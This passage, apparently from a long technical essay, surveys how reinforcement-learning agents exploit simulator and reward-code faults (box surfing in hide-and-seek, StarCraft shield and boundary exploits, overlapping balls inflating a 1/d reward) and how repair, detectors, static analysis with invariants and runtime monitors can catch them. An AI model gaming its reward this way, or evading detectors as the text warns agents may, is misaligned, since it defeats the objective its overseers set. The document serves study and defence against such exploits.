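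This kind of repair removes the exploit for every agent trained afterwards. It doesn't require choosing a tolerance, and it raises no false alarms. However, somebody has to notice the exploit first. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft project, recalls that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan until they looked at what the agents were doing.

Repairs can also be slow to test. Baker and colleagues needed 34 hours and 132.3 million episodes to reach the stage just before surfing. At that rate, 380 million episodes would take about 98 hours, so an engineer might have to retrain for four days after each repair to check for another exploit. New exploits often follow repairs. For example, the StarCraft agents earned extra reward by letting enemy shields recover and then damaging them again. After the researchers fixed that, the agents discovered the boundary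 exploit.

### Training the simulator against the policy that exploits it

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, search for exploits deliberately instead of waiting for them. Their method applies to learned simulators, which are models trained on data to predict the next state. They set up a game between two players. One looks for the policy whose return in the simulator differs most from its return in the real environment, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference:

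min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

V_π(M) is the expected return of policy π in the real environment M, and V_π(M̂) is its expected return in the simulator M̂. For example, if a learned simulator throws the puck upwards for no reason, a policy that triggers the throw might score 340 points in the simulator and none in reality. The second player has to change the simulator to close this gap of 340 points.

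Searching through all policies for the largest gap would take a lot of computation. Dann and colleagues show that an ordinary learning agent can do the search if its reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error. They prove that the largest gap is at most γL times the highest return such an agent could earn, where γ is the discount factor and L limits how sharply the expected future reward changes between nearby states. Their algorithm estimates where the predictions are worst, collects real data there, retrains the simulator and repeats.

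They tested it on five control tasks, with starting data that contained too few examples of difficult events such as foot contacts and collisions with joint limits. In the regions where these events occur, the error was lower than with standard training by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Accuracy in easier regions sometimes got worse as a result. For a pendulum, the error in difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. In a second experiment, policies trained entirely inside the learned simulators came close to the best possible real-world return on all four tasks. Policies trained in simulators from the standard method failed on three of them.

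The method needs access to the real environment, and the second experiment used a million steps from it. That "real" environment was a MuJoCo simulation, so the learned simulator would have reproduced any fault in MuJoCo. The guarantee also fails if the data don't cover the states that an exploiting policy visits. An engineer with a hand-written physics engine could still use the search to find where the engine's predictions differ from a real robot's behaviour, but would have to fix the code by hand.

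### Detecting exploitation from training records

Engineers who can't compare the simulator with reality can look for signs of exploitation in the rewards and actions recorded during training. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six detectors and ran them on 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. One detector compares the reward with a separate measure of the true objective, and another looks for unusual sequences of actions. A third, for environment bugs, flags scores far outside the normal range.

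Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. On these episodes, 78.4% of the combined system's alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught 81.7% of the hacking episodes (its recall). It increased computation by less than 5%. At these rates, it would catch about 174 of the 213 hacking episodes in every 1,000 and raise about 48 false alarms. Most training runs probably contain less hacking than these episodes did. If 1% of episodes involved hacking and the error rates stayed the same, the system would raise about 69 alarms per 1,000 episodes, and about eight would be correct.

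The environment-bug detector had a precision of 75.1% and a recall of 79.8%, but these figures come from few examples. Three other kinds of hacking made up almost 90% of the cases, which leaves fewer than 50 labelled episodes for environment bugs and two further kinds combined. The detector also bases its normal range on the scores themselves, so if an agent discovers a fault early in training, the scores it earns from that fault may come to look normal.

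Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs a well-defined true objective and that agents may learn to evade the detectors. New behaviour can also be hard to detect from statistics. In hide-and-seek, the recorded box movement rose only slightly when the seekers learned to surf. The rewards didn't show changes in strategy any more clearly, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to stop the surfers by locking the boxes. Baker and colleagues expect that useful statistics will become harder and more expensive to design as environments grow.

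### A learned simulator in which robots almost never fell

Learned simulators are a difficult case for all these approaches. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a published neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, 50 times per second. Singh rebuilt the network, trained several versions on the 200 seconds of walking data its developers had released, and trained walking policies inside those versions. Singh then used the policies to control a model of the robot in MuJoCo.

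In three of the rebuilt simulators, the policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, or about one. In MuJoCo, the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes. The MuJoCo model probably didn't cause the falls, because the developers' own walking policy fell only once in 80 episodes there.

Singh's explanation is that the recorded data contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of falls to learn from. The policies also reached states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' policy did. They earned higher imagined returns than a policy trained in the developers' released simulator, although that policy fell in only 10% of its test episodes. An engineer who looked only at imagined returns would therefore have picked the policies that always fell.

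A monitor could check only some invariants inside such a simulator. Each predicted state contains the body's velocity and rate of rotation, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the angle, speed and torque of every joint, but not the body's height above the floor.

| Invariant | Can a monitor check it? |
|---|---|
| No joint turns past its limit | Yes, from the predicted angles |
| The gravity direction has length 1 | Yes, exactly |
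| Joint angles change as the joint speeds imply | Only approximately, at 50 predictions per second |
| Energy rises by no more than the motors' work | Approximately, if the engineer knows the robot's masses |
| Feet do not sink into the floor | No, because the height is missing |
| Momentum changes only through outside forces | No, because the network predicts foot contacts but not contact forces |

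Singh tested two of these. Rescaling the gravity direction to length 1 reduced the error after 368 steps by 3.5%. Forcing the joint angles to follow the joint speeds made that error 2.3 times as large, because the relation is only approximate. An alarm based on how well the angles matched the speeds was no better than chance at detecting when the simulator had gone wrong. Singh therefore advises against run-time alarms based on consistency checks. A robot that keeps trotting when it should be falling can still have plausible joint angles and speeds. Singh didn't test an energy balance, which might do better.

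These results also count against repair, because making the simulator more accurate on ordinary motion did not make it better for training policies. Singh trained the developers' simulator further on data from the MuJoCo model, producing 18 modified copies. All 18 predicted the robot's motion in MuJoCo better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk.

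The most successful check was to run a trusted walking policy inside each simulator and score how well it followed its commands. Ranking the original simulator and its 18 copies by this score gave much the same order as ranking them by how well their own policies walked, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means identical order. But a team building its first simulator may have no trusted policy. The copies also all came from the same original, so the check may only have measured how far each had moved from it.

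### Whether an exploit is a fault

Baker and colleagues counted surfing and the hiders' defence against it as two of the six strategies that emerged in their game. An engineer training a warehouse robot would treat surfing as a fault.

In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) distinguish two research goals. Some researchers want to solve a simulator, for instance to find the best way to play Go. Others use it as a proxy for learning in a setting they don't control, such as a water treatment plant. Some researchers called Go-Explore, an algorithm for Atari games, cheating because it jumps back to chosen earlier states. Vandergrift and colleagues reply that it isn't cheating if the aim is to solve the game. In a proxy it would be inappropriate, because nobody can reset a real water plant to an earlier state.

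They discuss how researchers use simulators but set aside the case of training a robot in simulation before using it in the real world. Still, how a simulator is used can settle whether an agent's behaviour is an exploit. If the simulator is the whole task, its rules define what is allowed, and surfing is a clever move. If it stands in for a physical warehouse, surfing is worthless because no robot could do it there. The lagoon in CoastRunners is a different case, because the agent followed the game's rules but the score failed to reward what the researchers wanted.

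For software agents, the simulator and the real setting can be the same. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a blog post about reinforcement learning, calls this "sim=real". If an agent finds a loophole in an online service, the loophole is real, and physical invariants don't apply to it. The engineer has to decide which world the simulator represents before writing invariants, because an invariant from the wrong world produces alarms about behaviour that nobody wants to prevent.

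### The reply from those who monitor

Supporters of monitoring can accept most of this criticism and still argue that invariants are worth having. An engineer can write the rule that solid bodies may not overlap in a few lines of code before training starts. That rule would have caught the vanishing ramp the first time it happened, even though nobody had thought of that exploit. Karl Sims's swimming and jumping creatures gained energy from two unrelated bugs. A single energy balance check could have caught both, whereas repairing the simulator requires someone to discover each bug separately.

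In a hand-written physics engine, a monitor that reads the simulator's state can also check for overlaps without the real robot, trusted policy or thousands of labelled episodes that the alternatives need. Its alarms can record the physics step and the two bodies involved, which helps the engineer repair the fault. The engineer can then leave the check running to see whether the fix worked.

The argument is weaker for exploits that break only the rules of a particular task. Once someone has seen the hiders run out of the play area, adding "no agent leaves the play area" to the monitor takes about as much thought as building a wall. The wall is the better fix because it lets the hiders keep learning to hide.

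## How many false alarms the assumptions remove, and what they hide

Adding an invariant to the assumption can also remove a static alarm that an engineer would otherwise see before training starts. This saves time if the alarm was false but hides a fault if it was genuine.

Let T be the set of inputs that trigger a particular fault in the reward code, such as a division by zero. An exact analysis over all inputs raises an alarm if T is nonempty. Under an assumption A, it raises an alarm only if T contains an input that A allows, so the alarm disappears when T ∩ A = ∅. The assumption has then removed a false alarm if no reachable state lies in T, and hidden a genuine one otherwise. The analysis gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't compute the reachable states.

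In *Astrée*, Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues (2010) apply the tool of that name, a sound commercial analyser that looks for overflows, divisions by zero and similar errors in C programs, to an eleven-line example. The program copies the position of a switch into a one-byte variable, and Astrée warns that the value might not fit, since the hardware could supply any integer. If the engineer declares that the switch has only the positions 0 to 7, the warning disappears. Astrée also warns that the sum of two constants is too large for the variable that stores it. No assumption about the switch can remove this second warning, because the error occurs at every switch position.

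### Imprecise analysis and missing facts

Some false alarms come from the analyser's imprecision, as when it treats `a1*a1` as a product of two unrelated numbers. These can be removed with a better abstract domain, the class of facts that the analyser can represent, such as intervals for single variables or limits on the difference between two. Changing the domain excludes no inputs, so a sound analyser still reports every genuine fault.

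Other false alarms arise because the analyser lacks facts about the environment. Blackshear and Lahiri (2013) point out in *Almost-Correct Specifications* that even fully precise checkers report failures when nothing constrains the environment. According to *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier*, Microsoft's device-driver checker had this problem when engineers applied it without a model of the surrounding system. The warning about the hopper's forward term is one of these false alarms, since only an assumption about the torso's speed can remove it.

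An engineer can therefore give an analyser two kinds of help, which Souyris and Delmas distinguish in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*. The first is hints about how to analyse the program. Astrée checks these, so a bad hint wastes time. The second is assumptions about the program's environment. Astrée accepts these without proof and warns only if it can show that one is always false, so a false assumption can hide an error.

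### Alarm counts from flight-control software

The best-documented reductions in false alarms come from Astrée's use on aircraft software. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) describe how they refined the analyser on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could treat its alarms as false. On their main program, which had 132,000 lines of C, false alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions. They attribute the reduction to the refinements, each of which typically removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms, because one imprecise result spreads to all the code that uses it.

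Their analysis did include assumptions about the environment, mainly ranges for a few hardware registers and a maximum running time. But they don't report how many alarms there would have been without these assumptions.

At Airbus, Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe the process on another control program, of about 200,000 lines. They declared the range of every hardware input before the first run. They also limited the main loop to 3.6 million cycles, which would be ten hours of flight at 10 milliseconds per cycle. The alarm count then fell in stages:

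| Stage | Alarms left |
|---|---|
| First run, with all input ranges declared | 467 |
| After a change in how the analyser widens ranges | 327 |
| After analysing an interpolation function separately for each table index | 11 |
| Final result | 0 |

Astrée's developers removed the first 140 alarms by adding an option to widen less often. Widening speeds up the analysis of loops by jumping to a wider range. Before this change, one frequently used piece of code took inputs between about −5,000 and 6,700, and Astrée put its output between −1 million and 1.4 million. When the result passed through the same code again, the range grew to the largest the number format allows.

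The next 316 false alarms came from a function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table, and from code that used its results. In the example that Delmas and Souyris examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée combined entries from different places in the table and so treated zero as a possible difference. Analysing each index separately solved this, and required no new fact about the aircraft because the table was part of the program.

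So the declared ranges removed none of these 456 alarms. They had probably already prevented many others, since an unrestricted input can make even a simple sum overflow, but counting those would require a run without the ranges. Later reductions also came from changes to the analyser. According to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012), its developers added and refined domains until they had removed every false alarm on a family of Airbus programs of up to a million lines.

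At least two of the last 11 alarms were genuine. One was for the sum of two constants that Kästner and colleagues later used in their example. The other was for a possible division by zero. The code checks that two hardware registers each hold at least 25, then divides by their sum. Since the hardware can change a register at any moment, both could fall to zero between the check and the division. If the engineers had declared that the registers never fall below 25, the alarm would have disappeared but the fault would have remained.

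Two genuine alarms among 467 are easy to overlook, and two among 11 are not. Removing noise helps an engineer find real faults as long as the method for removing it doesn't also remove the faults. (Kästner and colleagues describe all 467 alarms as false, which doesn't fit the two Airbus accounts.)

### Measurements of assumptions themselves

Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues made a more direct measurement in *Verification Modulo Versions* (2014). They extracted conditions on the environment from an old version of a program, such as "this library call returns a positive number", and assumed them when analysing a new version. This reduced the number of alarms by 72.6% on the three largest projects in one open-source code base.

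That figure can include alarms about real bugs, so it is not the share of alarms that were false. The method uses necessary conditions, meaning that the old program is certain to fail whenever one of them is broken. If an alarm disappears under these conditions, the new version can fail at that point only in an environment where the old version would also have failed, so a bug in both versions can stay hidden. Logozzo and colleagues accept this because programmers usually care most about bugs they have just introduced. An engineer editing reward code could use the same approach to find newly introduced faults, but not to prove a reward bound.

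In *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz tested what happens when assumptions fail. They studied Clousot, an analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform that deliberately makes assumptions, such as that integer arithmetic never overflows, partly to reduce false alarms. They added most of these assumptions to the code of six open-source projects as run-time checks, then ran the projects' own tests. Checking assumptions this way is close to monitoring the invariants behind a reward bound.

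The tests reached 396 methods that contained at least one assumption, and an assumption failed in 55 of them (about 14%). The rate ranged from under 2% to 26% across projects. Christakis and colleagues inspected all 70 places in the code where assumptions failed, considering every input to the method, not just the tested ones, and found no error that Clousot had missed.

This suggests that a broken assumption is often harmless. In a password-hashing library, for instance, the no-overflow assumption failed more than 102 million times, but every failure came from four statements in one loop where the programmers apparently expected overflow. A monitor that groups violations by cause would report all of these failures as a single problem.

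The result may not carry over to training, however. Ordinary software tests don't search for inputs that break an analyser's assumptions, whereas training reinforces any violation that raises the reward.

*Peer Pressure* (2026) compared a static analyser's verdicts on 600 code changes with attempts to exploit them. Of the 425 changes the analyser flagged as vulnerable, 35 had no working exploit, and of the 175 it considered clean, 19 had one. The comparison covered security flaws and didn't vary the assumptions, so it doesn't establish how many false alarms the assumptions remove or what they hide.

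There appear to be no published alarm counts for reward code, with or without invariants. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes *Eureka*'s check on generated reward code as a ranking of training results, which produces no alarm counts. The static checks in *From Language Models to Control Policies* come closer, but they apply to control code. In that paper's best run, one check correctly found a global variable that carried memory between calls.

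Compared with flight software, reward code probably benefits more from assumptions and less from better abstract domains. Much of Astrée's difficulty with flight software came from loops, digital filters and thousands of variables that affect one another over time. Reward code is short and has few loops, so most of its warnings probably come from unrestricted inputs, and only assumptions can remove those warnings.

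### A suppressed warning that was an exploit

Suppose the reward is `1 / d`, where d is the distance in metres between the centres of two solid balls with radii of 0.03 and 0.02 metres. When the analyser considers all inputs, it warns of a possible division by zero. If we assume the balls cannot penetrate each other, d is at least 0.05, so the reward is at most 20 and the warning disappears.

Now suppose the simulator lets the balls overlap by p metres. The reward when they are pressed together that far is

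1/(0.05 − p).

| Overlap | Distance d | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 m | 20 |
| 1 mm | 0.049 m | 20.4 |
| 1 cm | 0.04 m | 25 |
| 4 cm | 0.01 m | 100 |
| 4.9 cm | 0.001 m | 1,000 |
| 5 cm | 0 | division by zero |

At an overlap of 4 cm, the smaller ball is entirely inside the larger one, and the agent earns five times the proven bound. The suppressed warning pointed to this line of code, so an engineer who dismissed it as a false alarm would have missed the exploit.

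The agent can benefit without a division by zero. The reward exceeds 20 if and only if d is below 0.05, which is also the condition for the balls to overlap. The invariant therefore excludes every state that breaks the bound.

The incentive also grows with the overlap. The first millimetre of overlap adds about 0.4 to the reward, but going from 4 cm to 4.1 cm adds about 11. If the simulator allows a small overlap and the agent can push harder to increase it, training will favour pushing harder.

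A better abstract domain wouldn't have removed the warning, because the warning was correct for the inputs the analyser considered. Whether it was a false alarm depended only on whether the simulator could produce the inputs that triggered it.

### Recording which invariant suppressed which alarm

The engineer can use invariants to reduce false alarms without losing the warnings they suppress. Whenever an invariant suppresses a static alarm, the analysis should record the alarm, the line of code and the invariant. The monitor then checks that invariant during training. If the invariant is violated, the engineer can use the record to find which part of the reward code is at risk.

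Kästner and colleagues explain that Astrée's report file lists every fact the engineer supplied, so that engineers can recheck the facts when the program's operating conditions change. For reward code, the report would also need to link each fact to the alarms that depend on it.

An SMT solver can help establish these links. After proving that no allowed state gives a reward above B, many solvers can list the invariants used in the proof. The list may include unnecessary invariants, so it is safer to confirm it by rerunning the analysis with each one removed in turn.

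Take a reward with three terms, where d is the distance between the balls, q is the angle of a robot's elbow and v is the speed of a 1 kg ball:

```
near   = 1 / d
reach  = 1 / (3 - q)
speed  = 0.5 * v
reward = near + reach + speed
```

The assumption has three invariants. The balls don't overlap (d ≥ 0.05), the elbow stays between 0 and 2.5 radians, and the ball's kinetic energy is at most 50 J, which limits its speed to 10 metres per second. The three terms are then at most 20, 2 and 5, so the reward is at most 27. Dropping one invariant at a time gives this record:

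| Invariant dropped | Alarms that return | Bound on the other two terms |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | `near`: division by zero, no upper limit | 7 |
| Elbow limit | `reach`: division by zero, no upper limit | 25 |
| Energy limit | `speed`: no upper limit | 22 |

If the monitor reports that the elbow has passed its limit, the engineer can check `reach` first. The other two terms still total at most 25, provided their own invariants hold. This is more useful than knowing only that the bound of 27 no longer applies.

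Blanchet and colleagues ruled out run-time checking for their aircraft software, partly because changing certified code requires expensive recertification. Training code has no such restriction, so its engineers can monitor every invariant they rely on.

### Ranking the invariants

Counting the alarms that return when each invariant is dropped gives a rough ranking of which invariants to monitor most carefully. In the example, the overlap and elbow invariants each suppress two alarms, and the energy limit suppresses one.

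The count can be misleading when either of two invariants is enough to remove the same false alarm. Suppose the engineer adds a fourth invariant, that nothing moves faster than 12 metres per second. Dropping the energy limit now raises the bound on `speed` from 5 to 6 but brings back no alarm. Dropping the new speed limit changes nothing. Both invariants have a count of zero, although removing them together leaves the term with no upper limit. To catch this, the engineer can also start with no invariants and add them one at a time, or drop them in pairs.

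Testing every combination of invariants is slow for large programs. With ten invariants, dropping one at a time takes 11 runs, including the one that keeps them all, while trying every combination takes 1,024. At the six hours per run that Delmas and Souyris needed for their flight software, 1,024 runs would take 256 days. Testing every combination is probably feasible for a short reward function, where a run might take seconds.

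Conversely, removing an alarm may require two invariants together. The interval bound on the puck's speed needed both the energy limit and the floor, so dropping either one brings the alarm back, and the alarm counts towards both invariants' scores.

How the analyser treats errors also affects the alarm count. In an example from Souyris and Delmas, two consecutive lines divide by X, but Astrée warns only about the first because it assumes that the program stops there if X is zero. Such an analysis would report only one alarm for reward code that divides by d twice. Since NumPy and PyTorch normally continue after a division by zero, an analyser for reward code should also assume that execution continues.

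It may be more informative to rank invariants by how much the bound rises when each one fails by a plausible amount. An overlap of 4 cm adds 80 to the bound on `near`. An elbow that turns 0.4 radians too far adds 8 to `reach`, and 22 J of extra energy adds only 1 to `speed`. By this measure the overlap invariant matters far more than the elbow limit, although both suppress two alarms. Which failures are plausible depends on the errors the simulator makes.

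Both rankings measure how much the reward bound depends on an invariant. In hide-and-seek, the reward was at most 1 for every input, so no invariant suppressed an alarm about the reward's size. The hiders still benefited from pushing a ramp through a wall. An invariant with a score of zero may therefore be worth monitoring, because its violation can be a sign of exploitation.

### Weak, strong and contradictory assumptions

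Mistakes in an assumption have different costs depending on their direction. For the two balls, the correct invariant is d ≥ 0.05.

| Assumption | Proven upper bound | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 0 | none | The static alarm remains |
| d ≥ 0.02 | 50 | The monitor misses overlaps of up to 3 cm |
| d ≥ 0.05 | 20 | The monitor catches any overlap |
| d ≥ 0.06 | 16.7 | The monitor raises an alarm when the balls touch |
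| d ≥ 0.05 and d ≤ 0.04 | any number | The monitor raises an alarm at every step |

An assumption that is too weak never makes the bound false, but it leaves more static alarms for the engineer to investigate, and it can make the bound so loose that the agent can exploit a fault without exceeding it. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that, at a false alarm rate of 5% on a program of a few hundred thousand lines, investigating the alarms by hand would take several person-years. A reward function of fifty lines might produce a handful of alarms, so an engineer has time to examine each one before adding an assumption that removes it.

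An assumption that is too strong excludes states that occur in normal operation. An engineer might enter the larger ball's radius as 0.04 instead of 0.03, which gives d ≥ 0.06. Two touching balls yield a reward of 20, above the supposed bound of 16.7. This mistake would make a runtime monitor raise many alarms unrelated to exploitation, and without a monitor the engineer would trust a false bound.

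Das and colleagues' tool can catch such mistakes before training if the user gives it a value recorded in a real run, because it then rejects any assumption that excludes that value. For the balls, a recording of ordinary contact at d = 0.05 would be enough to reject d ≥ 0.06. The recording must come from behaviour that the engineer accepts as correct. If it included a simulator fault, the tool would reject the correct invariant for excluding the fault.

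A contradictory assumption removes every static alarm, so the result looks perfect. The consistency check described earlier detects the contradiction, as does a monitor at the first step of training. If a new invariant removes all the remaining alarms at once, the engineer should check for a contradiction before trusting the result.

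## Whether physics simulators keep to the invariants

In many physics engines, a robot that stands still sinks slightly into the floor. If the assumption forbids all overlap between bodies, it is false on nearly every step of ordinary training, so the reward bound covers almost none of the steps and the monitor raises alarms constantly. Assume-guarantee reasoning is practical only if engineers know how much a simulator violates its invariants in normal operation.

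### How engines keep solid bodies apart

Rigid bodies push on each other only while they touch, and they never pull. If d is the signed distance between two bodies and f is the contact force, then d ≥ 0, f ≥ 0 and d × f = 0. This is a complementarity condition because the last equation requires at least one of d and f to be zero. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains how conditions of this kind underlie many widely used simulators.

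Simulators only approximately satisfy the condition that bodies don't overlap. Most advance time in fixed steps, and a body falling at 2 metres per second moves 8 mm in a 4 ms step, so it can be above the floor at one step and inside it at the next. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet et al., 2023) explains that such simulators could avoid overlap only by moving the bodies back onto the surface, which takes too much computation for most robotics. A common substitute, the Baumgarte correction, adds a separating velocity proportional to the depth of the overlap, which stops overlaps from growing but doesn't prevent them.

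MuJoCo treats contact as a soft constraint. According to its *Computation*, each contact behaves roughly like a damped spring, which pushes overlapping bodies apart over several steps. Perfectly hard contact would require a softness term of zero, which MuJoCo doesn't allow. Its documentation argues that soft contact is realistic because all materials deform a little. Le Lidec and colleagues disagree, and call MuJoCo's softness a numerical trick that makes the equations easier to solve but impairs the simulation. The newer engine Genesis follows MuJoCo's conventions, and its *Rigid constraint model* also compares a constraint to a damped spring "rather than a rigid wall".

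PhysX, NVIDIA's engine, treats contact as a hard constraint. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it separates overlapping bodies within one step, unless that would exceed a maximum speed that the engineer can set. This keeps overlaps brief, but removing them can break conservation of energy. To leave a 2 cm overlap in 4 ms, a body has to move at 5 metres per second. If it weighs 1 kg and keeps that speed, it has gained 12.5 J that no motor supplied. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, MuJoCo pushed an object out of an equally deep overlap at about 1 metre per second, which would give a 1 kg body about 0.5 J.

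Rigid IPC, a method from 2021, guarantees that no step ends with two bodies intersecting. An engine like this could guarantee non-penetration instead of leaving it as an assumption, and reward code that reads the state only at the end of a step could then rely on d ≥ 0. The robot benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues studied run on MuJoCo and PhysX, which do not guarantee this.

Engines also permit some overlaps on purpose. By default, MuJoCo ignores collisions between a moving body and its parent body, because neighbouring links of a robot would otherwise always be in contact at the joint. "No two bodies overlap" is therefore the wrong invariant for most robots. The assumption should cover only the pairs of bodies that the engine checks, and the monitor should measure distances using the same collision shapes as the engine. MuJoCo, for instance, replaces a mesh with its convex hull, which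 fills in the hollow of a mug.

### A 1 kg body on a contact spring

The simplest soft contacts are penalty methods, which, as *Learning Data-Efficient Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017) explains, compute the contact force from the amount of penetration. Suppose the force is kp, where p is the depth in metres and k is a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. A 1 kg body comes to rest when this force balances its weight:

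p = mg/k = 9.81/10,000 m ≈ 0.98 mm.

Without overlap there would be no force to hold the body up. A monitor with zero tolerance therefore raises an alarm at every step, or 250 times a second if steps last 4 ms, even though the body's motion is normal and the simulator is working as designed.

In this model, a body twice as heavy sinks twice as far. MuJoCo scales its contact springs to the mass, so the resting depth is the same for light and heavy bodies. For a single contact, its documentation gives the acceleration as a mixture

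a = d·a_ref + (1 − d)·a_free.

Here d is not a distance but the "impedance", a number between 0 and 1 that sets how hard the contact is. a_free is the acceleration without contact, which is −g for a body under gravity, and a_ref is the acceleration the spring asks for, which is κp when the body is at rest. Setting a to zero gives

p = (1 − d)g/(dκ).

With d = 0.9 and κ = 2,500 per second squared (a time constant of 20 ms), the depth is 0.44 mm regardless of the body's mass.

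The largest depth in normal operation can be much greater than the resting depth. If the 1 kg body falls 10 cm onto the 10,000 N/m spring and nothing damps the impact, it sinks about 15 mm. A gripper that presses down on the resting body with 50 newtons pushes it 5 mm below its resting depth, and the agent controls that force.

Soft contacts also store energy. At the bottom of the 10 cm fall, the spring holds about 1.1 J. If the monitor counts only kinetic and gravitational energy, this energy seems to disappear as the body lands and reappear as it rebounds, over about four steps. Either the monitor has to include the spring's energy, ½kp², or its tolerance has to be wide enough to cover ordinary bounces.

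A stiffer spring would reduce the overlap, but *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes that stiff contacts require small time steps. Many integrators become unstable when the step exceeds about 2/ω, where ω is the highest natural frequency in the model. The 1 kg body on its spring has ω = 100 radians per second, so the limit is 20 ms. Reducing the resting depth to 0.01 mm would require a spring about 98 times stiffer, which would lower the limit to 2 ms. In September 2026, MuJoCo introduced an integrator, still under development, that keeps stiff contacts stable at any step length but adds damping.

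### Joint limits are often springs too

Many engines enforce joint limits in the same way as contact. MuJoCo's solver treats limits as frictionless contacts. In Genesis, according to its *Rigid Collision Resolution*, a limit acts whenever the signed distance to it becomes negative, meaning the joint has already passed it. Newton, another recent engine, can run MuJoCo's solver, and Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* describes how it passes each limit to that solver as a stiffness and a damping.

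Suppose an elbow has a limit of 2.5 radians with a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian. A motor that pushes against it with 20 newton-metres holds the elbow 0.2 radians past the limit. The earlier reward term `1 / (3 - q)` is then 3.3, although the analysis put it at no more than 2. With 50 newton-metres, the elbow reaches 3 radians and the code divides by zero.

The engineer can avoid this by setting the simulator's limit lower than the one in the proof. If the simulated limit is 2.2 radians and the motor's maximum torque is 20 newton-metres, the elbow settles at 2.4, and the proof can keep its limit of 2.5. A fast swing could still carry the elbow past 2.5, so the monitor remains necessary. MuJoCo's contact margin can prevent overlap in a similar way. It inflates the surfaces that the engine uses to compute forces, so with a 2 mm margin, a body that sinks 0.98 mm into the inflated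 surface is still 1.02 mm from the real one.

### Energy drift from the integrator

Energy can drift without any contact, because the integrator, the rule that turns accelerations into new velocities and positions, takes steps of finite length. Consider a 1 kg mass on an ideal spring, oscillating at ω = 10 radians per second, with steps of h = 0.004 seconds. Its energy E = ½(v² + ω²x²) should stay constant. Explicit Euler, the method behind Karl Sims's twitching swimmers, computes both updates from the old values:

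x⁺ = x + hv

v⁺ = v − hω²x

When we substitute these into the formula for energy, the terms containing xv cancel, which leaves

E⁺ = (1 + h²ω²)E.

Here hω is 0.04, so every step multiplies the energy by 1.0016. After 250 steps, or one second, the mass has 49% more energy than it started with.

Semi-implicit Euler changes only the position update, which uses the new velocity: x⁺ = x + hv⁺. With this change, the quantity

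½(v² + ω²x² − hω²xv)

stays exactly constant, apart from rounding. It differs from E by at most a fraction hω/2 of E, or 2%. The energy therefore moves up and down by about 2% around a fixed value, however long the simulation runs. MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler at all, and its documentation calls the semi-implicit version "strictly better".

The small oscillation still affects a monitor that checks the energy balance at every step. As the mass passes through the middle of its swing, semi-implicit Euler adds about 0.16% to the energy in one step (0.08 J for a mass with 50 J), the same as explicit Euler. Unlike explicit Euler, it removes this energy later in the swing. A check on single steps can't distinguish a harmless oscillation from a steady gain, but a running total can, because with semi-implicit Euler the total never varies by more than about 2 J.

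Other simulated systems can conserve energy less well than a spring does. The MuJoCo documentation describes a complicated pendulum that diverges quickly under two of MuJoCo's integrators, loses energy under a third, and conserves energy well under the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the forces four times per step. The monitor can tolerate an integrator that loses energy, because the energy balance is an inequality that permits losses, but the loss may still make the simulation less realistic.

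The energy can also come from the model file. MuJoCo lets an engineer define damping as a polynomial and doesn't check that the result always opposes motion. A damping force of v − 0.5v² slows a joint turning forwards at less than 2 radians per second but speeds up one turning faster. An energy balance that treats damping as a loss would catch this mistake.

### What comparisons of engines have found

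In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015), who acknowledge that they develop MuJoCo, ran identical models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. To measure numerical error without knowing the correct motion, they simulated each model with steps of 1/64 ms to produce a reference trajectory. They then restarted from points along it with larger steps and measured how far the motion departed from the reference.

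In one test, a simulated arm with 35 joint axes gripped a capsule and swung it around. The largest time step at which the capsule stayed in the hand was 1/32 ms for Bullet, 1/4 ms for ODE, 2 ms for PhysX and 16 ms for MuJoCo. Havok could not be tested because it had no working joint controller. Every engine tested held the capsule when the steps were small enough, so whether an engine satisfies an invariant such as "a firm grip does not slip" can depend on the time step.

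They also tested conservation laws on a humanoid floating without gravity. Bullet, Havok, ODE and PhysX stored each body's position separately and conserved linear momentum better than MuJoCo, which stored joint angles. However, hinges could come apart in those four engines but not in MuJoCo. Runge–Kutta conserved energy better than the other methods by orders of magnitude in smooth motion, but this advantage disappeared once bodies touched. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the engines have changed a great deal; in 2015, for example, PhysX ignored Coriolis forces.

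Le Lidec and colleagues avoided comparing whole products. They rewrote the contact solvers inside one common program, so that collision detection and everything else stayed the same. With one family of models, which includes MuJoCo's, a sliding cube hovered above the floor at a height of roughly

step length × friction coefficient × sliding speed.

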